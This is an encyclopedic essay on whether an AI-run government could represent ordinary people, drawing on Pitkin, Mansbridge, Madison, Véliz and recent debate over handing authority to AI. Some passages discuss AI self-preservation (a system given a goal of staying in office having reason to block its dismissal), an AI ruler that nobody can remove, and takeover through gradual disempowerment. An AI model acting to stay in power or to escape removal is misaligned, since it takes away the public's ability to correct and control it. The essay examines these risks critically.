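# Whether a government run by AI systems could represent the interests and feelings of ordinary people

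## What representation is, and what a government run by AI would be

In political representation, some people speak, decide and act in public affairs on behalf of others. Until recently the representatives were always human, whether elected, appointed or chosen by lot. Software now makes some administrative decisions by itself, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can discuss policy in ordinary language. Political philosophers have therefore begun to ask whether such systems could govern, and whether the people they governed would still have anyone to represent them.

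Suppose an AI system decides who receives a disability benefit. A woman who is slowly losing the use of her hands applies, and the system rejects her after processing her medical file. No official reviews the decision before it takes effect. When she asks whether anyone in the government represents her, she might want to know who put the system in charge and who can dismiss it, whether it understands what living with her condition is like, whether people in her position accept it as their representative, or whether its decisions do her any good. A government could have a good answer to one of these questions and a poor answer to another.

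### Pitkin's four senses

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated these questions in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), still the starting point for most discussions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she studied how people use the word "representation" and found four senses: formal, descriptive, symbolic and substantive.

Formal representation concerns the representative's institutional position. Authorization is how representatives get their power, and accountability is how the people they act for can punish them or make them answer for their actions. Neither sets a standard for how well a representative behaves, so an idle member of parliament who won a fair election is still fully a representative in the formal sense.

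The benefits system is easier to authorize than to hold accountable. A legislature that the claimant could vote for authorizes it by passing a statute that hands over the decisions. The threat of losing an election works on a politician who wants to stay in office, but a benefits system may have no such desire. Switching the system off would be more a repair than a punishment, though it would protect the next claimant.

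Sanctions often fail with people too. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued in 2009 that voters do better to rely mainly on selection, choosing someone who already has independent reasons to do what the voters want and then expecting explanations. The representative may simply give reasons, as the US Supreme Court does in its published opinions, or both sides may ask and answer questions. Mansbridge was writing about people, but selection also suits a machine better than sanctions do, because engineers can test a system at length before anyone gives it power. For this to work, the tests must predict what the system does in office, and its explanations must give the actual grounds for its decisions. Having a person explain the decisions does not guarantee honest explanations. In the literature review *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, Rymon (2025) repeats a warning from Crootof, Kaminski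 and Price that such a person may only supply reasons afterwards, without understanding how the algorithm reached its result.

In the descriptive sense, a representative is someone who resembles the people represented or has shared their experience, and the test is how close the resemblance is. The AI benefits system fails this test because it has no body, so it cannot have shared the experience of a claimant who has lost the use of their hands.

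Americans argued about how much such a failure matters in 1788, while they debated whether to ratify their constitution. Opponents complained that the House of Representatives would be too small to hold members from every class. One of them, Melancton Smith, said in a speech that representatives should resemble the people, know their circumstances and wants, sympathize with them in their distress and seek their true interests. Alexander Hamilton, in *Federalist, no. 35*, had already dismissed the demand for members from each class as impractical and unnecessary. He thought that artisans would vote for merchants anyway, and that a representative needed to know only the people's habits and ways of thinking and the country's resources. He considered asking for any other knowledge of the people's "interests and feelings" meaningless or absurd.

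Hamilton relied on more than a representative's knowledge, which a well-informed machine might have. He thought the strongest ties of sympathy were that a representative depends on his constituents' votes, and that he and his descendants must live under the laws he helps to pass. The public could give an AI administrator, meaning an AI system that itself makes binding public decisions, a rough version of the first tie by keeping the power to dismiss it. It is hard to see what could replace the second, since the system will never be subject to the rules it applies, such as disability rules.

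Pitkin herself thought that constituents should choose representatives for what they do, and not for what they look like.

Symbolic representation means standing for a people, as a monarch stands for a country, and it is measured by how far the people accept whoever or whatever stands for them. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain came close to measuring this acceptance for AI. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51% of Europeans surveyed supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. However, it is easy to agree to replacing "at least some politicians", and the respondents were judging the idea without having lived under such a government.

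The remaining sense, substantive representation, means acting in the interests of the people represented, in a way that responds to them. A machine is most likely to qualify in this sense, because the definition concerns conduct and leaves open what kind of thing the representative is. But acting in someone's interests is not enough. A vet acts in a dog's interest without being its representative. Pitkin required that the represented be people capable of their own action and judgment, whose wishes a representative need not obey but must be ready to take into account. If the benefits system paid exactly the right claimants but no objection could ever reach it, it would meet the half of her definition about interests but not the half about responding.

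### Who counts as a representative

Pitkin's formal sense can suggest that representation requires an election or something like it. In 2006 the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld proposed a more general theory, in which a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. On this view, a dictator's ambassador to the United Nations represents his country there because the other members accept him as its representative, even though its people had no say in choosing him.

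The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rehfeld's theory in terms of an audience accepting a person. But the status depends on the audience, not on the representative's inner life, so an audience that accepted a machine would seem to be enough. In later work on informal representatives (2024), Wendy Salkin holds that an audience can make someone a group's informal representative by relying on their word about what the group wants, even if they don't know this is happening. If so, a machine would not be disqualified because it was unaware that it represented people.

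AI systems may already have begun to become representatives. A large language model is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A ministry that asks one what disabled people want, and drafts its rules based on the answer, has gone some way towards making the model their informal representative, whether or not any disabled person agreed. Salkin insists that treating the model this way does not amount to authorizing it. Rehfeld's account easily allows for a non-human representative, because counting as a representative does not require being good at the role or having a right to it.

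### Delegates and trustees

Representatives sometimes disagree with the people they represent. A delegate then does what the people ask, while a trustee does what he or she judges best for them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, addressing the voters who had just elected him to Parliament. His colleague had told them that their instructions should bind their members. Burke answered that their wishes should weigh heavily with him, but that he owed them his judgment as well as his industry, and would betray them if he gave it up to their opinion. He argued that legislation was a matter of reason, and that it was unreasonable for one group of men to hear the arguments when another group, three hundred miles away, had already decided. He also said that a member should not press Bristol's interest against the good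 of the whole nation.

Proposals for AI government also divide into delegates and trustees. The physicist César Hidalgo has suggested giving every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's own answers and data, which would act as a delegate and negotiate legislation with other citizens' bots. The "algocrat" that Lechterman imagines is a trustee. It would have data about citizens' preferences, but it would decide for itself which of them deserve weight and follow its own judgments about justice and the common good. Burke's complaint about instructions applies well to Hidalgo's bots, because they do the arguing and the citizen never hears arguments that might have changed her mind. Lechterman likewise faults Hidalgo's scheme for neglecting public debate.

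In 2009 Rehfeld split the old distinction into three questions: whose good representatives aim at, whose judgment they rely on, and how much the threat of sanctions affects them. The answers can vary independently. Burke followed his own judgment about the nation's good, but Bristol's voters could still remove him. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he had caused so much discontent by 1780 that he withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. An algocrat might have the same aims and independence without having to face an election.

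### Preferences, interests and feelings

Delegates follow people's preferences, which are what people say they want or show by their choices. Trustees act in people's interests, which are what is good for them whether or not they ask for it. Feelings are distinct from both, and the claimant's case shows how much the three can differ.

Her stated preference is for a monthly payment and no further contact. Her interest may lie in something else, such as hand therapy and adapted tools that would keep her in work she is good at for another ten years, but the programme offers these only to people who attend regular assessments. She feels humiliated because a stranger at her last assessment timed her while she tried to button a shirt. Paying her and leaving her alone would satisfy her preference but neglect her interest. Enrolling her in therapy would serve that interest, but it would go against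 what she asked for and put her through another timed test. Someone who knew about the shirt might find another way to assess her, and she might then want the therapy.

None of the three is easy to determine. Some writers would infer people's preferences from records such as purchases and searches, but Lechterman points out that a night of scrolling may reveal a person's vices better than her values. Interests are even harder to determine. Pitkin allowed that they may be things that are good for people regardless of what they want, while the philosopher Brian Barry held that a policy serves a person's interest when it gives them more chances to get whatever they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no agreed account of interests that researchers could measure, and reports that political scientists have used expressed preferences instead. Engineers who build an AI administrator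 will be tempted to do the same, since they need a measurable target.

The quarrel of 1788 left two standards for representing feelings. Hamilton wanted representatives to inform themselves of the people's dispositions, while Smith wanted them to sympathize with the people. A machine might meet Hamilton's standard but be incapable of meeting Smith's.

### Four degrees of AI rule

"A government run by AI" could mean anything from AI that assists officials to AI that holds supreme power, and arguments about one arrangement often fail for another. In the mildest case, an AI system acts as an adviser. It summarizes evidence or drafts a bill, and a human official decides. The distinction between an AI adviser and an AI administrator is not firm, however. Rymon describes research on "automation bias", the habit of approving whatever the machine recommends, and on officials who gradually lose the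 skill to do the work or check it.

At the next level up, an AI system administers set rules. People choose the goals and the system applies them case by case, as in the disability example. Rymon, following the political scientists König and Wenzelburger, gives two conditions for this to work: the objectives must be clear and stable, and the decisions must recur in a regular enough pattern to learn from. Thousands of similar benefit claims meet the second condition well, but the first is harder to meet. If a statute refers to people "unable to work", somebody has to turn that phrase into scores and thresholds, which is a political choice even though it looks technical. When the public disagrees about the goals themselves, as when predictive policing brings the goal of reducing crime into conflict with civil liberties, the system has no settled objective to apply.

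An AI system could also hold an office in which it made policy within some remit and could be dismissed by voters or a parliament. Developers have put forward AI candidates, including a chatbot named Alisa to run against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. In 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Elected officials negotiate compromises, manage staff and sit on committees. Lechterman finds it inconceivable that a chatbot could do all this without human supervision, though he grants that a more advanced AI agent might.

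The most extreme case is an AI ruler that nobody can remove. The law might forbid removal, or the system might control the means of removing it. Even if people kept the legal power to dismiss the system, they could not use it if no one were left who could run the benefits office by hand. A handover is the deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems meant to serve them, and whether people could rightly make one is disputed.

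### Alignment, and three answers to the claimant

With each step up, more depends on the aims the system actually pursues. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend for it. Developers of large language models first train the model to predict text, then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two or more answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Because the resulting behaviour comes from many examples rather than a list of rules, developers have to test how it carries over to situations the examples did not cover.

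A claim that an AI system is aligned must also specify with whom. A benefits system could be perfectly aligned with a ministry that wants to cut spending, and it would turn the claimant down exactly as its makers intended. It would represent her only if it were accountable to the public it governs, including her.

People disagree about whether that is possible, or would be enough. Some hold that a machine cannot represent her at all, because it has never had a body, a livelihood or anything else at stake in the decision. Others think an AI government could represent her better than politicians do, since it could know far more about her circumstances and would have no career to protect or donors to please. Still others maintain that even if it decided every case well, it would lack legitimacy, because good decisions alone do not give a government the right to rule.

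## The case that a machine without human experience cannot represent people

People who think a machine could never represent a woman claiming disability benefit can give at least four reasons: it cannot know what her life is like, it belongs to none of the groups she belongs to, it loses nothing if it decides her case badly, and it may not be the kind of thing that can be responsible for anything. Each reason needs its own argument, because a machine might know a great deal about her and still have nothing at stake.

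### What only experience can teach

The argument from knowledge is that a machine cannot represent people who are hungry, grieving or humiliated, because it has never been through any of these itself. On this view, a representative has to know what hunger, grief or humiliation is like, and nobody can know that without experiencing it, however much they read.

The usual illustration comes from Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees something red. He concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones. He later gave up that conclusion, but the argument about representation needs only the observation that her studies had left something out. A language model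 seems worse placed than Mary, because she at least knew what it was like to see.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul applied a similar idea to large decisions, such as whether to have a child. Becoming a parent teaches people something they could not have learned beforehand and changes what they want, so they cannot decide by imagining how much they will like it. They could rely on other parents' reports, but Paul worries that people who ran their lives this way would give up too much of their own point of view. That worry does not apply to an official who decides on benefits for thousands of other people. The official ought to rely on what people who have lost the use of their hands report about it, and a machine can take in far more of these reports.

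David Lewis argued in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary gains the abilities to recognize, remember and imagine red, but learns no new fact. He granted that experience is the only practical way for people to get these abilities, though he thought brain surgery might in principle provide them too. If Lewis is right, it matters what a representative would use the abilities for. Someone who can imagine humiliation will foresee that the claimant would rather lose money than have a stranger time her with a shirt again. A machine that has processed thousands of complaints about assessments might foresee this too. Peter Allen, in *Experience, Knowledge, and Political Representation* (2021), counts both knowledge and capacities among what people gain from experience. A machine might match some of the capacities even if it could not gain the knowledge.

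Human representatives also lack most of the experiences on which they legislate, so requiring those experiences would disqualify every parliament. For example, men have passed laws about childbirth, and wealthy members have set the level of unemployment benefit.

A defender of the argument can answer that these legislators have had similar experiences. A man who will never give birth has been in pain and afraid, and he can use those experiences to imagine childbirth, whereas a machine has none to draw on. This is a good answer, but if similar experience is enough, the question becomes how well a representative can judge an unfamiliar life. People often judge badly from what they know, and politicians even misjudge what their own voters want. The argument therefore shows that a machine depends entirely on what people have told it or otherwise left on record, but not that this is always too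 little.

### Interests that nobody has put into words

A machine that relies on people's testimony cannot learn about a problem they have not yet described. In spring 2020, people whose COVID-19 symptoms would not go away found one another online, recognized at once that they had the same condition, and named it long COVID before doctors had a category for it. A benefits system trained on earlier medical files would have had no category for it either.

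In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), Anne Phillips argues that parties offer voters ready-made packages of ideas, and that concerns missing from every package may reach a parliament only when the people who have them sit in it. Others have made much stronger claims, such as that a man can never represent a woman. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Mansbridge rejects such claims because they imply that women cannot represent men either, and that any woman can represent all women.

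Her answer to the question in her title is "a contingent yes". A disadvantaged group has most to gain from representatives who share its experience under four conditions: the group and those in power communicate badly, often because of distrust; its interests are still "uncrystallized", meaning that no party or candidate has taken a position on them; others have long considered its members unfit to rule; or its members see the government as having little legitimacy. In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), she found these conditions still relevant in most cases.

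Her account gives a more careful argument against the machine than the argument from knowledge does. When one of the four conditions holds, a group needs representatives who have shared its experience. A machine has shared no group's experience, so it will represent the group poorly in those conditions, though perhaps perfectly well in others.

Mansbridge thinks that a right-handed legislator can represent left-handed people when their interests are known and the legislature only has to count votes, provided that he would lose the next election if he ignored them. But when legislators are still working out what a policy should be, say on the design of surgical instruments, a left-handed member may raise a difficulty that had not occurred to anyone else. An AI system that applies settled benefits rules is doing something closer to counting votes. If it redesigned the rules, it would be working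 out policy, and nobody could tell it in advance which experiences were going to matter.

Mansbridge's best example of an uncrystallized interest comes from the US Senate in 1993. Senator Jesse Helms had attached an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed it, objected, and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat the amendment. She had probably never mentioned the issue in her campaign, and no voter would have punished her for missing it. Mansbridge attributes Moseley-Braun's response to a sensibility that came from her experience.

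A present-day language model would probably flag that amendment, because Moseley-Braun and many others have put the objection in writing. An offence that nobody has yet described would be a harder test. Mansbridge writes that in negotiations, representatives who share their constituents' background can find the constituents' unspoken interests within themselves. A machine would have to look elsewhere. It might detect, for example, that claimants with hand conditions stop attending after the timed test, before any of them has complained. That would be an advantage over an official who sees one file at a time. But it would only establish that something was wrong, and somebody would still have to ask the claimants what it was. Mansbridge allows that outsiders can learn about a group from its members' writing, from friendship and from the hard work of building coalitions with them, but a language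 model has only the writing.

People who distrust a representative do not tell him what he needs to know. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh was the natural ally of the campaigners for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US constitution. He suggested wording based on the existing Fourteenth Amendment, but the campaigners suspected him of weakening the text and refused. A young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical", which added to their distrust. The amendment later failed in the states, largely because of uncertainty that Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have reduced. She suggests, though it cannot be tested, that a powerful woman senator might have convinced the campaigners.

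The statistical evidence is mixed on whether a shared background makes people more willing to communicate with their representatives. Claudine Gay's data, which Mansbridge reports, indicated that Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black representative than a white one. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women, she found no such difference. The effect therefore depends on the group, and willingness to communicate with a machine may also vary. Some claimants might tell it things they would hide from an official who had humiliated them, while others would see it as part of the same ministry.

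A developer could try to make the machine seem familiar, as politicians already do with themselves. President Gerald Ford, campaigning in Texas, tried without success to eat a tamale in front of Mexican American voters. Mansbridge calls such gestures "pseudo-description". Voters take accent, food and turns of phrase as signs of a shared life, and with human candidates they are often right. A machine with a local accent would not have lived that life, and a group that already distrusts the government could trust it even less after finding this out.

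The remaining two conditions concern who people see in government. A legislature with few Black or female members suggests to everyone that Black people and women cannot rule, and Mansbridge cares most about what it suggests to the advantaged. A machine in office would not correct this impression. It might remove the sight of one group ruling the others, but only because every group would be equally absent. Members of an excluded group also could not see people like themselves in the chamber and so feel that they had been present when it made its decisions.

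A group also needs more than one voice. Mansbridge contrasts two Black members of Congress: William Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee and therefore did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and George Crockett, who condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. She argues that the two together represented Black Americans better than either would have alone. A single AI administrator offers everybody the same voice. Its operators could run many copies with different instructions, but the operators would then decide which disagreements within a group to represent.

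However, legislators who share an experience with their constituents do not necessarily act on it. In the early 1970s New Hampshire had the highest percentage of women legislators of any American state, and Irene Diamond found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. Resemblance can even protect bad representatives. One Black congressman told the political scientist Carol Swain that Black voters were so loyal to their incumbents that they hardly monitored them. A machine could not rely on that sort of loyalty. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), Mansbridge herself says that one drawback of descriptive representation is that it draws citizens' attention to legislators' backgrounds and away from their capacity and desire to make good policy. The same problem arises when someone rejects a machine only because it has never been ill.

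### Living under one's own decisions

*Federalist, no. 57* (1788), probably by James Madison, lists the ties that would keep members of the House of Representatives from oppressing the people. One is that every law the members make will apply fully to themselves and their friends. Madison thought this gave rulers and ruled common interests and feelings, and that governments without these turned into tyrannies. Hamilton relied on the same tie, which an AI administrator lacks.

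Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their case against machine judges on equality. Their premise is that in a democracy, those who make decisions should also be subject to the effects of such decisions. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she might have been sitting there, so the verdict is something that equals do to one another. A machine cannot stand trial, so they conclude that it should not judge people, even if it judges more accurately, until the legal system has robot defendants. They do not rely on the claim that people catch errors machines miss, because they expect that claim to weaken as the technology improves.

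Ancient Athens went further than most states in having citizens take turns governing and being governed. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, the city chose the five hundred members of its governing council by lot each year, and most male citizens served at some point. Afterwards they went back to living under the council's decisions. The essay argues that people become citizens by sharing responsibility for consequences with others whose lives are tied to theirs, and that no AI system can provide this. But only ten to twelve per cent of the people under Athenian authority were citizens with political rights, and they governed slaves and foreigners without expecting to become either.

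Modern governments fall short in much the same way. Judges who are citizens uphold deportations, adults legislate for children, and a rich legislator can cut a benefit that he will never need. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only for "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed. The rich legislator meets that standard, because he could have been born poor and may yet become disabled. But if the requirement is read this broadly, every human being meets it and no machine does. It is then almost the same as requiring a judge to be human, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

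Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies more directly. He accepts that role reversal is necessary when people judge, but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. Madison's worry fits this reading quite well. He feared a legislature that would exempt itself and its friends from the laws, and a machine has no friends to exempt. But preventing self-dealing does not supply the common feeling that Madison also wanted. An administrator without malice or greed could still be harsh because it gave too little weight to how its rules affect people.

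Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) put something close to that feeling at the centre of a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and cannot be automated even in principle. Engineers could make a system lenient, for example by having it waive the repayment of an overpaid benefit whenever repaying would leave a claimant unable to buy food. A defender of mercy could say that this is only a milder rule, and that someone shows mercy when she is entitled to insist but chooses not to because she sees herself in the other person. If so, a machine that sees itself in no one cannot be merciful. The claimant would keep her money either way, so how much the lack of mercy matters depends on whether she also wanted someone to choose to spare her.

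Engineers might try to give a machine something to lose. Reinforcement learning already uses penalties, but a penalty is a number that changes how the system behaves later, and it is a loss to the system only if something can matter to it. Engineers might instead give an AI administrator the goal of staying in office. This would be unwise, because the system would then have a reason to prevent people from dismissing it, and the power of dismissal is their main hold over it. The system would also still not share the claimant's fate. Madison wanted lawmakers to be bound by the same laws as everyone else, and facing deletion is very different from losing the money for rent.

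A government could do better by requiring ministers, and the directors and engineers of the company that supplies the AI system, to have their own claims decided by it, with no private way around it. They would then have a reason to find out how it treats people, although a healthy minister might not file a claim for years.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Carissa Véliz, in *Moral Zombies* (2021), argues that algorithms are morally in the same position. To be responsible for hurting someone, an agent must understand what it is to hurt them, and this requires having felt pain. Algorithms feel nothing, so they do not understand what they do and cannot be held accountable for it. What we call an algorithm's values would be a list of items with numerical weights. Véliz is writing about moral agency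 in general, but her argument applies to government if we add the premise that a representative owes something to the people represented and must be able to answer for failing them.

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather make a related argument about medicine in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022). They think a machine might work out what a patient feels but cannot be moved by it. They argue that being moved matters in care because a doctor who is moved attends to what troubles the particular patient, and because patients need to matter to someone. An assessor who had been moved by the claimant's struggle with the buttons might have put the stopwatch away. The argument applies less clearly to legislation, because a member of parliament cannot be moved individually by each of a hundred thousand constituents.

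Véliz's claim that understanding pain requires having felt it is open to doubt. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, but they can still learn that injuring others is wrong. She could reply that these people know fear, grief and other kinds of suffering, which does give them a starting point that a machine lacks.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for what an AI government does. Courts hold ministries and companies liable even though they have no feelings, but a ministry is run by people who can feel shame or lose their jobs. An AI administrator would also have people behind it, including those who authorized, built and maintained it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" when a machine learns to behave in ways its makers could not have predicted, so that it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. An AI administrator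 that nobody could remove would widen this gap, because the people in charge could not stop it.

If Véliz is right, a machine cannot answer for its decisions, and some person must. This is a serious objection to letting a machine rule alone, but a weaker one to the claim that it can act in the claimant's interest and respond to her. Pitkin's substantive sense of representation concerns conduct, and a machine could conduct itself excellently without experiencing anything.

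### Problems that nobody has defined

In *The Epistemic Impossibility of an Artificial Intelligence Take-Over of Democracy* (2023), the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that the nature of politics prevents machines from governing, and that better data and more computing power will not change this, contrary to a common assumption. Machines do well when someone has defined the problem and can measure success, but political problems are ill-defined, and people disagree about what the problem is as much as about how to solve it. Innerarity concludes that machines cannot do the properly political part of politics, and he insists that this is a limit on their abilities, not a moral prohibition.

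The argument works well against a system that needs a formula to maximize, but less well against large language models, which routinely handle vague questions. If a ministry asks a current model whether "unable to work" should cover a pianist who has lost her hands but could still teach, the model will explain what is at issue, including the disagreement over what the benefit is for, and can suggest that the ministry has asked the wrong question.

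Deciding what the phrase means is still a political choice, even if the machine makes it sensibly. One could object that the machine had no right to make that choice, but this is a different objection, and it is a moral one after all.

*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) tries to measure what language models lack. Ceresa and Ceresa looked for patterns in the internal activity of three models that correspond to honesty and to civic notions such as role and responsibility. They then gave the models situations calling for judgment, without suggesting how to interpret them, and measured how far the activity leaned towards each pattern. In the oldest model, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role scored -0.047, which is close to zero. A newer model scored 0.905 on honesty but no better on the civic notions. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that such models treat people as separate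 individuals by default and have a poor grasp of the roles through which public life works. This is weak evidence about an AI administrator because all three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and a default can change once somebody tells the system which office it holds and what that office is for.

### Cold officials and silent constituents

All these arguments assume that feeling for people is good for government, which a long tradition denies. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber wrote that a bureaucracy develops its special character more fully the more it keeps love, hatred and all other personal feelings out of its work. Claimants have reason to want this, because an unfeeling official will not favour his cousin's application or punish a claimant for having been rude on the telephone.

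But Weber was describing officials. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that a politician's role is to take sides with passion and answer personally for what he does, whereas an official's honour lies in conscientiously carrying out orders even when he disagrees with them. He thought that people with an official's virtues made bad political leaders. His view therefore supports letting a machine apply set rules but counts against letting it make policy.

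The psychologist Paul Bloom also criticizes empathy in politicians. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person, usually somebody near or similar to us, and leaves thousands in the dark. He describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. People who were simply asked what to do tended to leave her in her place in the queue. Those who were first asked to imagine how she felt tended to move her ahead of other children, some of whom presumably needed the treatment more.

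Bloom's argument against empathy supports AI government less than it first seems to. He objects to feeling what others feel, and would replace it with compassion, by which he means caring about people and wanting them to do well. A machine that lacks empathy does not necessarily have compassion. It may not even escape empathy's bias, because developers train language models on writing and ratings from people who share that bias.

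Representatives also already speak for those whose experience they do not share. Courts appoint guardians to speak for infants. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who acts for people not yet born. In 2017, New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality and two guardians to speak for it. If a person can represent a river, it seems arbitrary to say that a machine could not represent a person merely because it has never been one.

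The comparison fits the claimant poorly, though. Infants and rivers have guardians because they cannot speak for themselves, whereas the claimant can speak and can object when her representative gets her wrong. Pitkin would place such guardians closer to the vet than to the member of parliament, since those they look after cannot judge what they do. Guardianship shows that someone can look after another's interests without sharing their experience, but it does not justify treating competent adults like infants. Guardians are also people, who can reason from their own lives and have other people to answer to.

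### If the machine were conscious

The arguments so far have assumed that AI systems feel nothing, which nobody knows how to confirm. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, checked AI systems for indicators of consciousness drawn from the leading scientific theories. It found no system of the time to be a strong candidate for consciousness, but no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. This method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this, and thinks that consciousness may depend on being alive. As of 2026 researchers have not settled the disagreement and have no accepted test. Asking a language model whether it has feelings is little help, because it has learned to talk about them from people who have them and would do so fluently whether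 or not it had any.

Véliz's objection would not apply to a conscious machine that could suffer and understood from its own experience what suffering is. Consciousness would do less to help the machine know what people's lives are like. A mind in a data centre might have experiences that are nothing like hunger or failing hands, and it could find those things harder to imagine than even the least sympathetic minister does. Consciousness also would not make the machine a member of any group that people had excluded from power.

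A machine that could suffer would come closer to sharing the fate of the people it governed, because it would have something to lose, but it would also have interests of its own that might conflict with theirs. It might want more computing power when a claimant wants a larger payment, and the public budget would have to cover both. Madison's fear of rulers who exempt themselves from their own laws would apply to it, and the reply that a machine has nobody to favour would no longer work. People would also have obligations to it. Switching it off to protect the next claimant might wrong it, which is not a concern with a machine that feels nothing. A legislature that appointed an AI administrator today would not know whether it could suffer.

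## The case that an AI government could represent people better than politicians do

Critics who object that an AI lacks human experience compare it with a representative who has shared people's lives and feels for them, while defenders of AI government compare it with the politicians people actually have. Defenders also tend to start from a different view of what a government is for.

### The state as a service provider

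The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in October 2026. Supporters of handover think that humans should put their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests well. Alexander finds this plausible. He distinguishes it from "successionism", the belief that AI systems should take over the Earth even if this means killing people or overriding their interests, which he considers very bad.

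He thinks the idea seems strange mainly to people who see the state as the expression of a nation, with one of their own at its head. He prefers the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals, by providing services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. On this view, people automate a service once a machine does it better. Cities would use robots to collect rubbish if robots did it more safely and cleanly than humans, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

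It is hard to know how many people agree with him. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. One of them, who builds AI at a large company, told Teslo that he did not want it but could see no alternative. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* that turning government over to AI was a terrible idea, and that letting AI drive a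 car or design a drug was a different matter. Senior figures at Meta and OpenAI also publicly opposed a handover.

Mills writes that people who favour handing over authority often cite self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for humans to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer. But everyone agrees that a crash is bad, just as everyone on a street wants the bins emptied. A legislature decides who pays for disability benefits, who receives them and what claimants must do to get them, and people disagree on these questions. A claimant also cannot take her claim to another state the way a household may be able to switch waste companies. Alexander could answer that human legislators face the same disagreements and often settle them badly. That is true, but he would then need to explain what settling them well means, which the comparison with services does not help him do.

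### Soldiers, a president and a parliament

Alexander describes five proposals, ordered from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", does not put an AI system in any political office. He argues that an elected leader who secretly wants to be a tyrant usually fails because he needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight for him, most of whom believe in democracy. Once AI systems can do both jobs, that check disappears. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but broader argument that states and economies have served people's interests because they needed people's participation. It concludes that replacing people is dangerous even if no AI system ever seizes power. Alexander expects the replacement to happen anyway and asks whom the AI systems should then obey.

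A president whom a robot army obeys can stage a coup whenever he likes, and if the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs must also approve its orders, they can all seize power together. Alexander also considers having a majority of voters approve every order with their own cryptographic keys, but doubts that anyone would do this. He would therefore align the AI soldiers to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He admits that this is already a kind of handover, because the country's freedom would ultimately depend on what its machines value. He points out that it now depends on what human soldiers value, although the new arrangement would be more final.

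The name "Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. The Turkish army long saw itself as the republic's guardian, and in 1960 and 1980 it overthrew elected governments in the republic's name. Machines assigned to defend democracy would also have to judge when it is in danger. If a president postponed an election during an epidemic, they would have to decide whether he was being prudent or staging a coup, and no one could overrule them if they were wrong.

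In the next proposal, Americans amend their constitution to let an AI system run for president. Alexander imagines a 2028 election between four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned future version of Claude. It is more intelligent than its rivals, cannot lie, has no selfish motives and takes advice on whatever it does less well. It has thought carefully about when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public, and its policies are closer to the reader's than any other candidate's. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote for it. He expects people to answer that it must have some hidden flaw, which he thinks is too cynical because machines already lack many human failings. He adds that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama cannot have cared much about having a president who looked like them, and presumably wanted competence and decency.

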